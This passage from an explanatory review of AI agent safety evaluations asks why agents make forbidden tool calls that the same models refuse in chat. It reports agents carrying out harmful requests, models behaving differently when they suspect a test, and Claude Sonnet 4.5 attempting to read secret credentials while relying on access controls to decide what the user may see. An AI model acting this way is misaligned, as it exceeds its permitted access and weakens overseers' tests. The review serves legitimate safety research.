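Harm can also be hard to recognise when it is spread over many innocuous steps. In chat, a request usually arrives whole, while an agent may come across the relevant facts one screen at a time. *SEAM* (2026) tests this with everyday hazards such as allergies and drug interactions, where the danger appears only when the agent combines two individually harmless facts. These are accidents during ordinary tasks, not harmful requests that the agent should refuse. Cartagena and Teixeira also cite work by Li and colleagues in which sequences of individually harmless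 tool calls led to harm more than 90% of the time.

Harm spread across several calls can't explain most of the differences described here, because the requests stated their purpose at the start. Of the 219 mismatches that occurred despite safety instructions, 167 involved a single forbidden call.

Third, a safeguard may cover only one product or one kind of output. For example, the safety instructions on Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai, improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. An agent that runs the same model in another company's harness wouldn't have those instructions, though its developer could add similar ones.

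Cartagena and Teixeira tested a program that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. With the ordinary prompt, it cut the share of runs that exposed personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. In a test that measures only the final outcome, the filter's effect would therefore look like the model's own behavior. Product filters probably don't explain the results of Gupta and colleagues, who ran models with downloadable weights in a minimal harness.

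### Are the requests too artificial?

*OSGuard* (2026) points out that many tasks in tests of computer-use agents make the harmful goal or the hostile setting explicit, while people who want help with a crime seldom state their aim so plainly. These tests include OS-Harm, which covers deliberate misuse, hidden malicious instructions and the agent's own misbehaviour in environments like OSWorld. *OSGuard* instead uses ordinary tasks that could cause damage if an agent carries them out carelessly. This is more realistic, but it tests caution, so it can't replace a test of refusal.

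Openly harmful requests should be the easiest to refuse, so if an agent carries out one that it refuses in chat, the failure is more worrying than it would be with a disguised request. A refusal is weaker evidence of safety, because the same agent might still help if the request were disguised.

The artificial tools are a bigger problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that theirs make the tasks easier and less realistic. A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, such suspicions had a moderate effect on behaviour, mainly on whether the model cooperated with misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 could tell which of two conversations was an evaluation 80% of the time. If fake tools look more like a test than a chat message does, some of the difference in refusals could come from how real the situation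 seems. To rule this out, testers would need to make both versions equally convincing.

Fake tools also leave out protections that a real workplace might have. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that the prompt was trying to manipulate it and decided not to comply, but then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools' access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The blocking program stopped it in that run, but in the runs without one, the tools returned whatever data a model requested.
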